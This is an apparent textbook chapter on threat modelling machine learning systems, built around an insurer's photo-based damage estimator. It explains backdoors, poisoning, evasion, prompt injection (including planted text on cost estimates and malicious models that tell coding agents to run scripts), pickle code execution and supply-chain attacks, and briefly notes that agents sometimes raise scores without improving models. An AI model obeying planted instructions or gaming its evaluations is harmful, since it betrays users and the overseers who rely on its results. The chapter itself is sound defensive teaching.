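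The team itself may introduce a weakness during preprocessing. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that also receives the camera data stored with each image. If the dog pictures are sharp stock photos and the cat pictures come from Facebook memes, the model may learn to tell cameras apart instead of animals. At the insurer, expensive garages may own better cameras, so the model could learn to link good cameras with high estimates. A customer who discovers this pattern can raise his estimate by borrowing a good camera, even though no one attacked the system during training. Preprocessing also includes making extra examples by rotating or recolouring images, and Mauri and Damiani warn that malicious examples are hard to spot among these.

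Borrowed models can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input sets off. To plant one, an attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and pairs them with the desired answer. The model learns the connection but works normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. The trigger may be a white square in the corner of an image, a change too faint to see or a physical object in front of the camera. Kiribuchi and colleagues also describe triggers made of ordinary content. For example, a model might report a car whenever a bird and a person appear in the same picture. The attacker has to plant the backdoor and later show the model the trigger, so at the insurer, the publisher of the base model and the fraudster would have to be the same person or work together. A downloaded model file can also carry code that runs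 when someone opens it, which is a conventional attack.

The training code is also worth checking. An attacker who changes the code can make the model memorise more of its training data than it should, then recover that data by querying the finished model. Inspecting the data would not reveal this attack, because the attacker does not alter the data.

An attacker can do harm by tampering with evaluation data, even though the model does not learn from it directly. Many teams stop training when the error on the validation set begins to rise. According to Mauri and Damiani, a single altered record may be enough to cause a false rise and end the training too soon. An attacker can also add easy cases to the test set so that a poor model gets a good score. In the model store, an attacker needs only a password to replace the approved model or bring back an old one with a known weakness.

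### Attacks on the inference pipeline

Evasion happens at the input. With full knowledge of a model, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the result. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest techniques, computes an altered image x′ from the original x:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the model's error, ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases that error, and ε is the size of the change. If ε is small, the picture looks the same to a person. In the best-known example, which Kiribuchi and colleagues retell, a model classifies a panda as a gibbon. A fraudster would replace J with the insurer's price estimate and change every pixel in the direction that raises it. Without access to the model's internals, he can try many variants and keep those that work.

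Research on evasion often concentrates on changes that people cannot see. Such changes matter while the adjuster looks at every photo, but once she stops, a fraudster can paint a crude dent into the picture or photograph someone else's car. The map should therefore describe the input attack as "a false photo" and treat invisible changes as one type.

Sponge examples are inputs designed to make a model do as much computation as possible, which slows it down for everyone and raises the computing bill. An attacker needs no inside knowledge to use them. Kiribuchi and colleagues suggest a cut-off, after which the system may fall back on simpler processing. The fallback then belongs on the map too, because an attacker can choose to trigger it. For example, if the insurer paid a flat sum whenever the model timed out, customers would soon learn to cause timeouts to get the payment.

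In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it many times and training his own model on the answers. He may sell the copy or use it to prepare other attacks in private. At the insurer, he could test as many edited photos as he liked on the copy and upload only the best one. The preview in the app makes extraction easier because it shows him an estimate without his filing a claim. Rounding the estimate or showing it only after confirmation would slow him down, and unusual query patterns may reveal the attack.

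Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker trains several "shadow" models to imitate the target, using data for which they know which records were included. They then train another model to recognise how the outputs differ for included and excluded records, and apply it to the target. The attack is serious if membership is itself sensitive. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where being in the data means having defaulted. At the insurer, it would reveal that someone once had a car accident, which is much less sensitive than the photos themselves. Related attacks try to recover a missing attribute of a person, a statistic about the whole dataset or the training examples themselves.

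Later in the pipeline, an attacker can change the model's estimate before it reaches the payment rule. McGraw and colleagues include this among their ten most important risks and note that such a change may be hard to spot because few people can say what the model's output should have been. If the system highlights the damage it relied on, a manipulated photo can falsify the highlighting too, which could mislead an adjuster during the trial. Unless the log records the model version for each payment, nobody can reconstruct a disputed case.

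Using a language model adds the threat of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the text or images that the model processes. The model receives the developer's prompt and the customer's material together and cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the material it should only process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instruction as a user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts it in a source that the system will read later, such as a web page or database. For example, a garage could write "treat all parts as original" in small print on a cost estimate that the insurer's model reads. The damage depends on what the model is connected to, so every tool and document source needs its own arrow on the map.

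### The path from inference back to training

Kiribuchi and colleagues depict the flow of operational data back into training as a normal part of an AI system. McGraw and colleagues treat this flow as a source of risk even when there is no attacker. They repeat a rumour that Google's translation system once learned from web pages it had translated itself.

The insurer could build a worse feedback loop without noticing. As long as garages send bills, each photo in the archive has a price that did not come from the model. Once payments are automatic, a customer may take the €1,200 and never have the car repaired, so no bill arrives. If the team records the amount paid instead, the next training round will treat the model's own estimate as the right answer and reinforce its errors, even those no attacker caused.

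A successful fraud would also corrupt the training data. The edited photo for which the insurer paid €1,400 enters the archive as an example of €1,400 in damage, so the evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack when the model is retrained. If a group files 400 such claims and the insurer retrains on 8,000 small claims, 5% of the new examples come from the fraudsters. The insurer can prevent this by training only on claims with an independent bill, but it has to record which claims have one, starting with the first automatic payment.

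### STRIDE and STRIDE-AI

Going through a map element by element is tiring, and people tend to find the threats they already know. Microsoft's STRIDE method gives them six threats to check for at each element: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Each threat violates one security property, and Mauri and Damiani redefined these properties for machine learning.

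| Threat | Property as redefined for machine learning | Violation at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | An answer verifiably comes from the model | Another program sends the payment rule an estimate |
| Tampering (changing data) | Unauthorised parties cannot change or add information at any stage | An intruder swaps bills in the archive |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Nobody can deny that the model gave an answer | The log omits the model version |
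| Information disclosure | Using the model reveals only its input and output | Queries reveal whose claims were in the training data |
| Denial of service | The model gives useful answers, clearly different from noise | Poisoned data makes all estimates worthless |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights) | Only authorised parties can send inputs and receive answers | A garage gains access to the customers' app |

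Mauri and Damiani's new definition of availability is a clear improvement on the one used for ordinary software, which counts a service as available if it responds. A poisoned model may respond promptly with nonsense. Mauri and Damiani also give an exact test for confidentiality. Model F is trained on the full dataset, and F′ on the same dataset with one record e replaced by a random one. Someone who observes F should learn no more about e than someone who observes F′. If a membership inference attack on e succeeds, F fails the test.

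In STRIDE-AI, the analyst looks up each asset, the properties it needs, the threats to those properties and known attacks. This leads her to assets such as validation data that a general security analyst would probably skip. The method's weak point is the word "unauthorised" in its definitions. The insurer allows garages to send bills and customers to send photos, so a padded bill or a photo of a painted dent comes from someone authorised to use the system. Mauri and Damiani do list companies that publish biased data to harm their competitors, but an analyst who works only from the definitions could miss an attack by a legitimate supplier.

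### The pedestrian-detection matrix

Zhang and colleagues published a complete STRIDE analysis of their pedestrian detector. A security engineer led the sessions, the architect mapped the data flows and a data scientist pointed out weaknesses in the model pipeline. They paired 16 elements with the six threats and gave each of the 96 combinations a likelihood and a colour for the severity of the impact. These rows show the likelihoods for the main parts of the system.

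| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of raw images | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Supplier of pretrained models | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| First data flow into the system | High | High | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Training process | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
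| Deployed detector | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Each of the three data stores | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

Only six of the 96 ratings are high, and five of those concern the incoming data, which helps a team decide where to begin. But the six categories are broad enough to group attacks that need different protections. Poisoning images during training and altering them during operation both count as spoofing and tampering at the same source. A team would do better to give training images and live images separate rows.

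An attack's rating also depends on where a team records it. Zhang and colleagues write in their discussion that altered inputs pose a high risk to the deployed detector, but they rate its tampering cell medium, perhaps because they had already counted the attack at the image source. Another project can't copy the ratings, either. They considered the exposure of street images a low risk, but the insurer's photos show driveways and come with names and policy numbers.

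### Risk lists and attack catalogues

McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning divided a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identified 78 risks. Their top ten includes well-known attacks, but also overfitting (memorising the training data instead of learning from it) and results that nobody can reproduce. In their view, an unreliable system cannot be secure. Using their list, the insurer would ask about cameras, feedback loops and compressed photos, all of which can cause problems without an attacker.

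The list is from January 2020, before language models became common products, so a team that uses one needs a newer source for prompts and tools. The generic system also ends at the model's output, so it doesn't include the insurer's payment rule. McGraw and colleagues intended the list as a starting point and say that each design deserves its own analysis.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how), with case studies. The September 2025 edition had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). MITRE (2026) has since reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, with wider coverage of language models and agents (systems that take actions on their own). EC-Council, which trains and certifies security professionals,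 gives a total of 170 techniques and 57 case studies.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades help a team avoid spending its budget on defending against attacks that have worked only in the laboratory. The catalogue includes attackers' preparations that a data flow diagram would not show, such as searching a company's publications for details of its model.

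No catalogue is complete, though. In 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues described five kinds of attack that they could not find in ATLAS, including one that undoes a model's safety training by training it further. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help collect 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They report that ATLAS lacked several of these, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces. But ATLAS already had a general entry for extracting a model, so the number of missing threats depends on whether variants of an attack are counted separately.

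The insurer needs more than one of these aids. With STRIDE, the team checks every element, the Berryville list adds design flaws, and ATLAS shows whether someone has carried out a similar attack. None of them covers a customer splitting one repair into three claims, so the team also has to ask the adjuster and the fraud department.

### Three methods tried on one company's system

There is little evidence on how well such methods work in practice. For *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) screened 337 papers, found eight suitable publications and compared three methods on a real system. The AI-as-a-Service framework applies STRIDE to groups of assets. ADMIn organises attacks by whether they target the dataset, the model or the input. ThreatFinderAI has its own symbols for AI assets and a software tool that draws on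 ATLAS and other catalogues.

The system belonged to a small company and uses rented language models to write market reports from customers' emails and PDF attachments. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 stores, 27 flows and 2 external entities. The researchers applied all three methods themselves, focusing on four processes that use generative AI. They then compared the results with a list of the ten main risks for language model applications, published by the software security organisation OWASP. Nine of the ten risks applied to this system.

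ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine risks: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoning and excessive use of resources. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered the same risks except prompt injection. All three methods missed the other five: the supply chain, unsafe handling of outputs, excessive freedom to act, leaks of the system prompt, and misinformation. These omissions are serious for the insurer because its base model is a supply-chain risk and its payment rule lets a model spend money.

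Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-step scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". ThreatFinderAI received the highest average on every criterion, including the effort needed for regular use. ADMIn scored lower than the other two on finding relevant threats and suggesting clear remedies, perhaps because a third of it concerns attacks on models and the company does not build models. All three methods did worst on threats that involve human behaviour, such as trusting a wrong answer.

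Of the threats, the developers found it most useful to learn about prompt injection, poisoning and data leaks. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own the risk of leaks through cloud services. Before adopting a method, they wanted templates or checklists, short training sessions, a clear owner for each threat and a connection to the ticket system they already use.

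These ratings are first impressions from one team. The developers never used the methods, so they were guessing at the effort involved, and they may have liked ThreatFinderAI partly because the report described its tool. The coverage results are more informative, although the researchers had to judge which findings matched which OWASP risk. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite earlier research in which STRIDE took considerable time and analysts still overlooked threats. A second person should therefore review the finished map, ideally someone who did not help draw it.

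### Five threats to the insurer

A walk through the insurer's map would produce dozens of entries. The five below enter at different points and need different protections.

| Threat | Who acts, and where | What happens | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated bills | A garage, through the labels | The model learns prices that are too high | From the first training run |
| Backdoored base model | The model's publisher, or someone who replaced the file, working with a fraudster | A certain sticker on the car raises the estimate | Planted before the first run, profitable once payments are automatic |
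| Edited photos | A customer, at the upload | He uses the preview to find a false photo that pays just under €1,500 | Mainly after the adjuster leaves |
| Payments reused as labels | Fraudsters, through the log | Successful frauds and honest errors become training examples | From the first retraining after automatic payments begin |
| Leaked photos | An intruder or employee, at the archive or log | Customers' homes and number plates become public | From the first day |

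The threats can also build on one another. A fraudster who copies the model through the preview will edit photos more effectively, and each edited photo that succeeds may later raise the estimated price of similar damage. Removing the preview would be slightly less convenient for the insurer but would weaken both threats, whereas protecting the archive would not affect either. The leak involves no machine learning, so a team that worked only from a list of attacks on models would have missed it.

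Membership inference and sponge examples are not on the list because membership inference would reveal little about a customer, and sponge examples would mostly delay payments, provided that a claim goes to an adjuster when the model times out. The team should still record both attacks and the reasons for excluding them, because those reasons may stop being true. For example, if the insurer began training a model on injury claims, learning that someone was in the training data would reveal that they had been hurt.

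## Security risks of the prototype itself

An attacker can benefit from attacking a prototype before any customer uses the product. Suppose one of the insurer's data scientists copies the claims archive to a rented cloud machine and downloads an image model and a few dozen software packages. She works in a notebook, a browser document that mixes text with runnable code. To save time, she uses her own login, which also gives access to the company's storage and its other projects. An intruder on this machine could see customers' photos, use its expensive processors and get into other company systems, whether or not the model works.

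The insurer's normal security review may not cover the machine, because the review starts when someone asks to release a product. The machine's users may also have had little security training. According to *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security on average than conventional software developers.

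### Copied data and open servers

The copied archive contains the same driveways and number plates as the original but usually has less protection. The claims system logs who opens a file and deletes old claims on schedule, but a folder on a rented machine does neither. The team also creates more copies when it saves resized versions of the photos and when its notebooks store the example pictures they display. All of these copies remain after the insurer deletes a claim from the archive.

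Anyone who can open a notebook server can run code on the machine behind it. Foundjem and colleagues list the Notebook project among the machine learning repositories with the most prominent vulnerabilities, alongside TensorFlow and NumPy. A team may still put such a server on the open internet to show a colleague a result, and then forget to take it down.

Researchers at the security company Wiz measured how often this kind of mistake happens with LiteLLM, a program that gives a team access to many providers' language models through one interface. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes their scan of roughly 3,000 installations reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Strangers could use such a server to run language models at the owner's expense. The researchers also found a flaw that let a logged-in user take full control of the machine.

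### Packages that change overnight

Python programmers install most packages from PyPI, a public collection. A command that names a package without a version fetches the newest release and any other packages that release needs. The same script can therefore install different software from one day to the next. Teams prevent this by pinning, which means naming the exact version of every package.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the releases were available for about 40 minutes. They searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They reached teams that had not pinned a version, including some that had never chosen LiteLLM but used an agent tool that depended on it. LiteLLM's official Docker image,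 a ready-to-run copy of the program, was safe because its developers had pinned its packages. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* puts the possible number of affected organisations above 2,500, though estimates vary considerably. An early assessment would have caught the weakness by checking which exact versions the team installs and who decides when they change.

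Pinning does not protect a team that pins a malicious version. In November 2026, attackers added malware to two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package. OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) notes that both came from the genuine publisher's account, so checking the publisher's name would not have revealed the malware. The malware ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use the package. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the attackers pushed both versions in about half an hour.

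A waiting period adds protection with little effort. If the insurer's team had installed only releases that were at least a week old, it would have avoided the March attack, because PyPI removed the malicious versions within the hour. The team would need an exception for urgent security fixes.

### Secrets in scripts

Experiments need keys for storage, code repositories and rented models, and the quickest place to put a key is in the script or its configuration file. LiteLLM's developers did this with an experimental platform on which coding agents proposed changes to the company's code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written by one of the company's engineers, describes the consequences.

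On 27 May 2026, someone published a configuration file containing the platform's master key. The team noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a token, which works like a password, for the code-hosting service GitHub. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave control over every repository.

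The attacker used it to collect more tokens and redirected the release process to a malicious repository. He then started a release under one stolen identity and approved it under another. Approval normally required an account tied to a device in the office, but the team had relaxed this rule that week to release more often. (Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.)

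The resulting version went online on 21 October. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz puts the number of downloads at about 49,000 in roughly two hours. The attacker was trying out stolen cloud logins less than five hours after the upload. The malware also took browser passwords, tokens for AI developer tools and the keys LiteLLM stores for model providers, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

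On the platform's first day, someone could have asked what the worst use of each key would be. For the GitHub token, the answer would have been "publish anything under our name", which is far too much access for an experiment. Someone should also have been responsible for revoking leaked keys, because anyone who had already copied a key could still use it after the file was deleted.

### How loading a model can run code

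To share a model, its publisher serialises it, which means turning the objects in memory into a file. Python's standard format for this is pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can misuse these instructions.

1. The data scientist calls her framework's loading function, for instance `torch.load` in PyTorch. It finds the pickle data inside the model file and passes it to Python's pickle interpreter.
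2. The interpreter carries out the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item first.
3. One instruction imports a Python function by name. An honest file names a function that rebuilds part of the model. A malicious file names `posix.system`, which passes a command to the operating system.
4. Further instructions put the function's input on the stack, in this case the attacker's command.
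5. An instruction called REDUCE runs the function with that input. The command now has the same access to files and keys as the data scientist.
6. At the STOP instruction, the interpreter returns the object on top of the stack. The attacker can make this a working model, so she notices nothing.

The attack is over before she gives the model a photo, and no accuracy test will reveal it. Pickle also remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), the most popular of which had 7.2 million downloads a month.

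### What "safe" formats and scanners leave open

Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store a model as data in a fixed layout, without instructions for Python. PyTorch's `weights_only` option reads a pickle file but accepts little more than numbers. Both approaches block the attack above, so the insurer should prefer them. But the team also needs code that defines how the model uses those numbers, and the risk remains if that code comes from the same stranger.

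In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (September 2025) examined five popular frameworks and five hubs. By design, six of the thirteen ways they list of saving a model let a file run any code. Hugging Face was the only hub with documented scans of uploaded models. They then studied Skops, a library for scikit-learn models, and the "safe mode" of the Keras framework. Both tools promise to restore a complete model safely, and both describe the model in JSON, a plain text format for data. The researchers found six previously unknown ways to run code through these tools. With permission, they uploaded an example of each to Hugging Face several weeks after the flaws became public.

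| Tool | How the file runs code | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | It names an operating system function as a layer of the model | Unsafe |
| Keras | It calls one of Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | None (one scan never finished) |
| Keras | It uses an older format, for which Keras silently ignored safe mode | Unsafe |
| Skops | It moves from a harmless object to Python's internal functions | Safe |
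| Skops | It puts a harmless name in the field that Skops checks and the real one in the field that Skops uses | Safe |
| Skops | It is really a pickle file, which Skops loaded without a warning when creating the model's documentation | Unsafe |

The two "Safe" labels were wrong because none of Hugging Face's scanners supported the Skops format. Two harmless Keras models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code. The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws, but Digregorio and colleagues found that many people were still downloading Keras versions from 2023. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

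The researchers also surveyed 62 people without telling them the study was about security, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. The respondents rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running four short programs.

| Program | Average comfort | Respondents worried that the model could run code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
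| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

PyTorch's option is the stricter of the two, yet it reassured people less. This may be because of its name, or because users of `weights_only` have to supply the model's code themselves. A hub such as Hugging Face would make 39 of the 53 participants more comfortable. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. Still, the effect of the words "safe mode" is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹).

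Attackers and researchers have since found more ways around safe settings. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a setting that blocks code supplied with a model. VPNCentral's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE Flaw Can Run Code Through Malicious Model Configs* describes a flaw that let a crafted configuration file run an attacker's code even with this setting on. The flaw was made public in June 2026. In November, the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of them hid a Windows remote-control program after the model's weights. Both also had a manipulated chat template, the small script that formats each prompt, which made the model begin every reply with a command to unpack and start the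 program. Loading the model did not run the program, so the attack depended on a person or a tool running the command.

Scanners also produce too many warnings. Hugging Face's pickle scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues, and about a third of the scanned pickle models on the hub carry a "caution" label. Data scientists who see that label every week will probably stop reading it. Another scanner missed every example of an attack that changes one of Python's lookup tables and then loads the dangerous function by number instead of by name. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their collection and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. But they built both the scanner and the collection, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to the scanner.

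The insurer should therefore treat any downloaded model as an untrusted program. The team can load it for the first time in a container, an isolated environment on the machine, without access to customer data, keys or the internet.

### Datasets that run code

An outside dataset can be just as dangerous. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines. The dataset exploited a loader that could run code from elsewhere and a configuration file whose templates the system evaluated. The intruder took over the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack in many thousands of small steps. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models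 or datasets.

This happened in a company's regular data processing, but a data scientist who opens an outside dataset on her own machine takes the same risk, usually with fewer protections. The assessment should cover whether anything from outside can run code when the team opens it, and what that code could access. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, recommends the same controls for a data scientist's machine as for a server that automatically builds and tests software.

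### Coding agents

Coding agents now carry out many experiments. These are language models that write code, run it and use the results to decide what to do next. A data scientist at the insurer might ask an agent in the evening to try twenty training settings, and she would read its summary in the morning. Unless someone restricts it, the agent can do anything her account allows, including reading the claims archive, installing packages, using the keys stored in her settings and sending data over the internet.

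The agent also reads text from strangers, including model descriptions, web pages and the comments in downloaded code. Prompt injection is more serious here than in a chatbot because the agent can carry out a planted instruction as a command. Three of the five models that malspark found were built for such attacks. When a user typed "What is", they output instructions for any coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

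An agent can also leak secrets by mistake. In November 2026, the security company JFrog investigated an agent that was publishing malicious models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the malware ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after the first upload and published the agent's API key and database password. This agent was working for a criminal, but an agent at the insurer could make a similar mistake if it had customer data and permission to publish.

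The assessment should list each agent as a separate user with its own account. A one-day access token for a single repository is enough for most experiments. The team should run the agent in a container that holds only the experiment's data and can connect only to approved addresses. Asking a person to approve every command is weaker protection, because after many harmless requests most people approve the next one without reading it. Approval works better for rare actions, such as installing a new package, publishing a file or deleting data. The team should also deny the agent access to the final test set, since agents sometimes find ways to raise a score without improving the model.

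### A minimum assessment for the first day

The team can answer the following questions in a short meeting before anyone copies data. The questions supplement the one-page threat model and the record of origins.

| Question | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|
| What real data do we need, and when will we delete it? | The smallest useful sample, with a deletion date and a person responsible |
| Who can reach the machine? | Named people with individual logins; nothing open to the internet |
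| What is the worst use of each key? | Damage limited to this experiment |
| Who revokes a leaked key, and how quickly? | A named person, the same day |
| Which package versions do we install? | A pinned list with no releases from the past week, except urgent fixes |
| How do we open outside models and datasets? | First in a container without data, keys or internet access |
| What can our coding agents do? | Work in their own account and container, with approval for rare actions |
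| How would we notice an intruder? | Alerts for unusual spending and large downloads |

If the team is missing any of these answers, it can still start, but only with made-up data on a machine that has no access to the company's other systems.

The choice of data matters most, because it determines what a thief could take.

| Data | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (made-up records or generated images) | A leak harms nobody; the team can share it freely with agents and outside tools | It says little about accuracy on real damage; a generator trained on real claims may reproduce some of them |
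| Masked (real photos with faces and plates blurred, and names, policy numbers and location data removed) | It keeps the real damage and the real bills | A neighbour may still recognise the house; blurring a plate may hide a dent beside it |
| Real, unchanged | It gives the most reliable picture of accuracy | A leak exposes everything |

The insurer's team could write and test its code with synthetic data, then measure accuracy on a few thousand masked claims. It should use unchanged photos only if masking distorts the results. To find out, the claims department could run the model on masked and unchanged versions of a few hundred claims, on its own protected system, and give the team only the two accuracy figures.

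### Moving the prototype into main development

Before main development begins, the team decides what happens to each part of the prototype. It should not carry over any part that it can easily recreate.

| Rebuild | Verify again | Revoke or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, accounts and permissions | Origin and content of datasets and labels | All keys and tokens from the prototype |
| Notebook code and agent-written code that the product needs, as reviewed programs | The base model, downloaded again from its original publisher | Copied claims, resized photos and saved notebook output |
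| The trained model, through a new training run on the clean system | The package list, checked for known malicious versions | Unused models, agent logs that contain customer data, and old servers |

Most models of this size are worth retraining. If the new model performs about as well as the old one, the team's records are probably complete. If it does much worse, the prototype depended on something nobody wrote down, such as an extra folder of photos. But retraining removes only what an intruder changed in the finished model. Padded bills in the training data or a backdoored base model would also affect the retrained model, so the team has to check the data and the base model separately.

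A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. If the file was malicious then, it still is. Converting a pickle model to Safetensors removes the instructions that could run code, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the model's weights. The team also has to do the conversion in a container, because opening the pickle file can run those instructions.

The team should revoke the keys first, since an intruder with a working key can return after the clean-up. It can keep the prototype's data until the rebuilt pipeline has passed its tests, but the gate decision should include a deletion date and the name of the person who will confirm the deletion. Otherwise the copies may outlast the project, and the team may lose track of which machines they are on.

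## Questionnaires and attack trees for developers who are not security experts

A security specialist has to attend the gate into main development and examine each new data source or interface. Many teams have no such specialist, and a specialist in ordinary software security may never have dealt with a poisoned model. Researchers have therefore tried to let developers do much of the assessment themselves. Usually an expert draws a diagram or writes a list of questions covering what an attacker needs, and many teams then use it without the expert.

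### Who knows the model and who knows the attacks

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning and found that most of the engineers and incident responders (staff who deal with an attack under way) lacked the skills to secure a machine learning system. A year later, Boenisch and colleagues concluded that practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because they put functionality first. Mink and colleagues conducted 21 interviews and attributed the problem to a lack of exposure to the attacks and to the tools for studying them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises these studies and gives the number of participants in Boenisch's as 72.

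Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. Ten had worked with machine learning and nine with cybersecurity. Five had come across a security problem in a machine learning project. The researchers report that people with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. This is weak evidence, because with 12 people, one or two different answers could change the result. The measure of concern is also questionable, because the appendix gives the statement behind it as "Machine learning is essential in today's computer ecosystem", which has nothing to do with attacks.

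In their second, more telling study, 15 students, ten of them specialists in information security, tried two capture-the-flag challenges, in which players manipulate a prepared system to obtain a hidden code. In the first, they had to train a small text classifier with suitable sentences, and 12 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would confuse one product with another, and nobody managed it in the 15 minutes allowed. Almost all the students had played such games before, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning from them. The results suggest that general security training does not automatically carry over to machine learning models, although failing a short puzzle is not the same as overlooking a risk at work.

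In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues analysed answers from 139 practitioners and found evidence that people had already got around AI systems in practice. Most of these studies are several years old or very small, so they are a poor guide to how many developers lack the knowledge today. But they agree that a team needs to know both the model and the attacks to judge whether an attack could work, and that the people who know the model seldom know the attacks.

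### How ASRA-Q divides the work

Researchers at the Japanese company Fujitsu have worked on this problem since at least 2019, using attack trees. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below. All the conditions under an AND node must hold, while one is enough under an OR node.

Morikawa, Shimizu and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposal of Threat Analysis for Adversarial Machine Learning*, used attack trees to estimate how likely an attack is. To make the work easier, they included only attacks specific to machine learning. Their trees could also show intermediate conditions, such as the attacker first building a substitute model, which imitates the target, to practise on. They wanted designers and developers without security training to be able to estimate the risks within a few hours.

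The developers still had to work with a tree, however. Yajima and Inui (2022), in *A New Approach for Machine Learning Security Risk Assessment*, removed that task and had developers answer yes/no questions about the system's specification instead. Yajima, Inui and colleagues (2023), in *ASRA-Q*, turned this into a framework with two phases. (The name stands for AI Security Risk Assessment by Selective Questions.)

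In the preparation phase, an expert in machine learning security does the following:

1. She takes one attack method at a time and extracts the conditions that must hold for it to work.
2. She joins these conditions into an attack tree for that method.
3. She writes a yes/no question for each condition.

In the assessment phase, the developers answer the questions and receive the results. They need to know their system, but they do not have to understand why a condition matters or how it combines with others. The expert's work is also reusable, because the conditions for copying a model are much the same at an insurer and a bank.

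Yajima and colleagues had developers try the framework on systems of their own choice. The developers found some vulnerabilities and commented positively on the method. Developers can therefore find real problems this way, which was the aim, but the trial does not show how many they missed. A developer who overlooks a serious weakness may be just as pleased with the questionnaire as one who finds it. A harder test would give the same system to developers and to an expert and compare the results.

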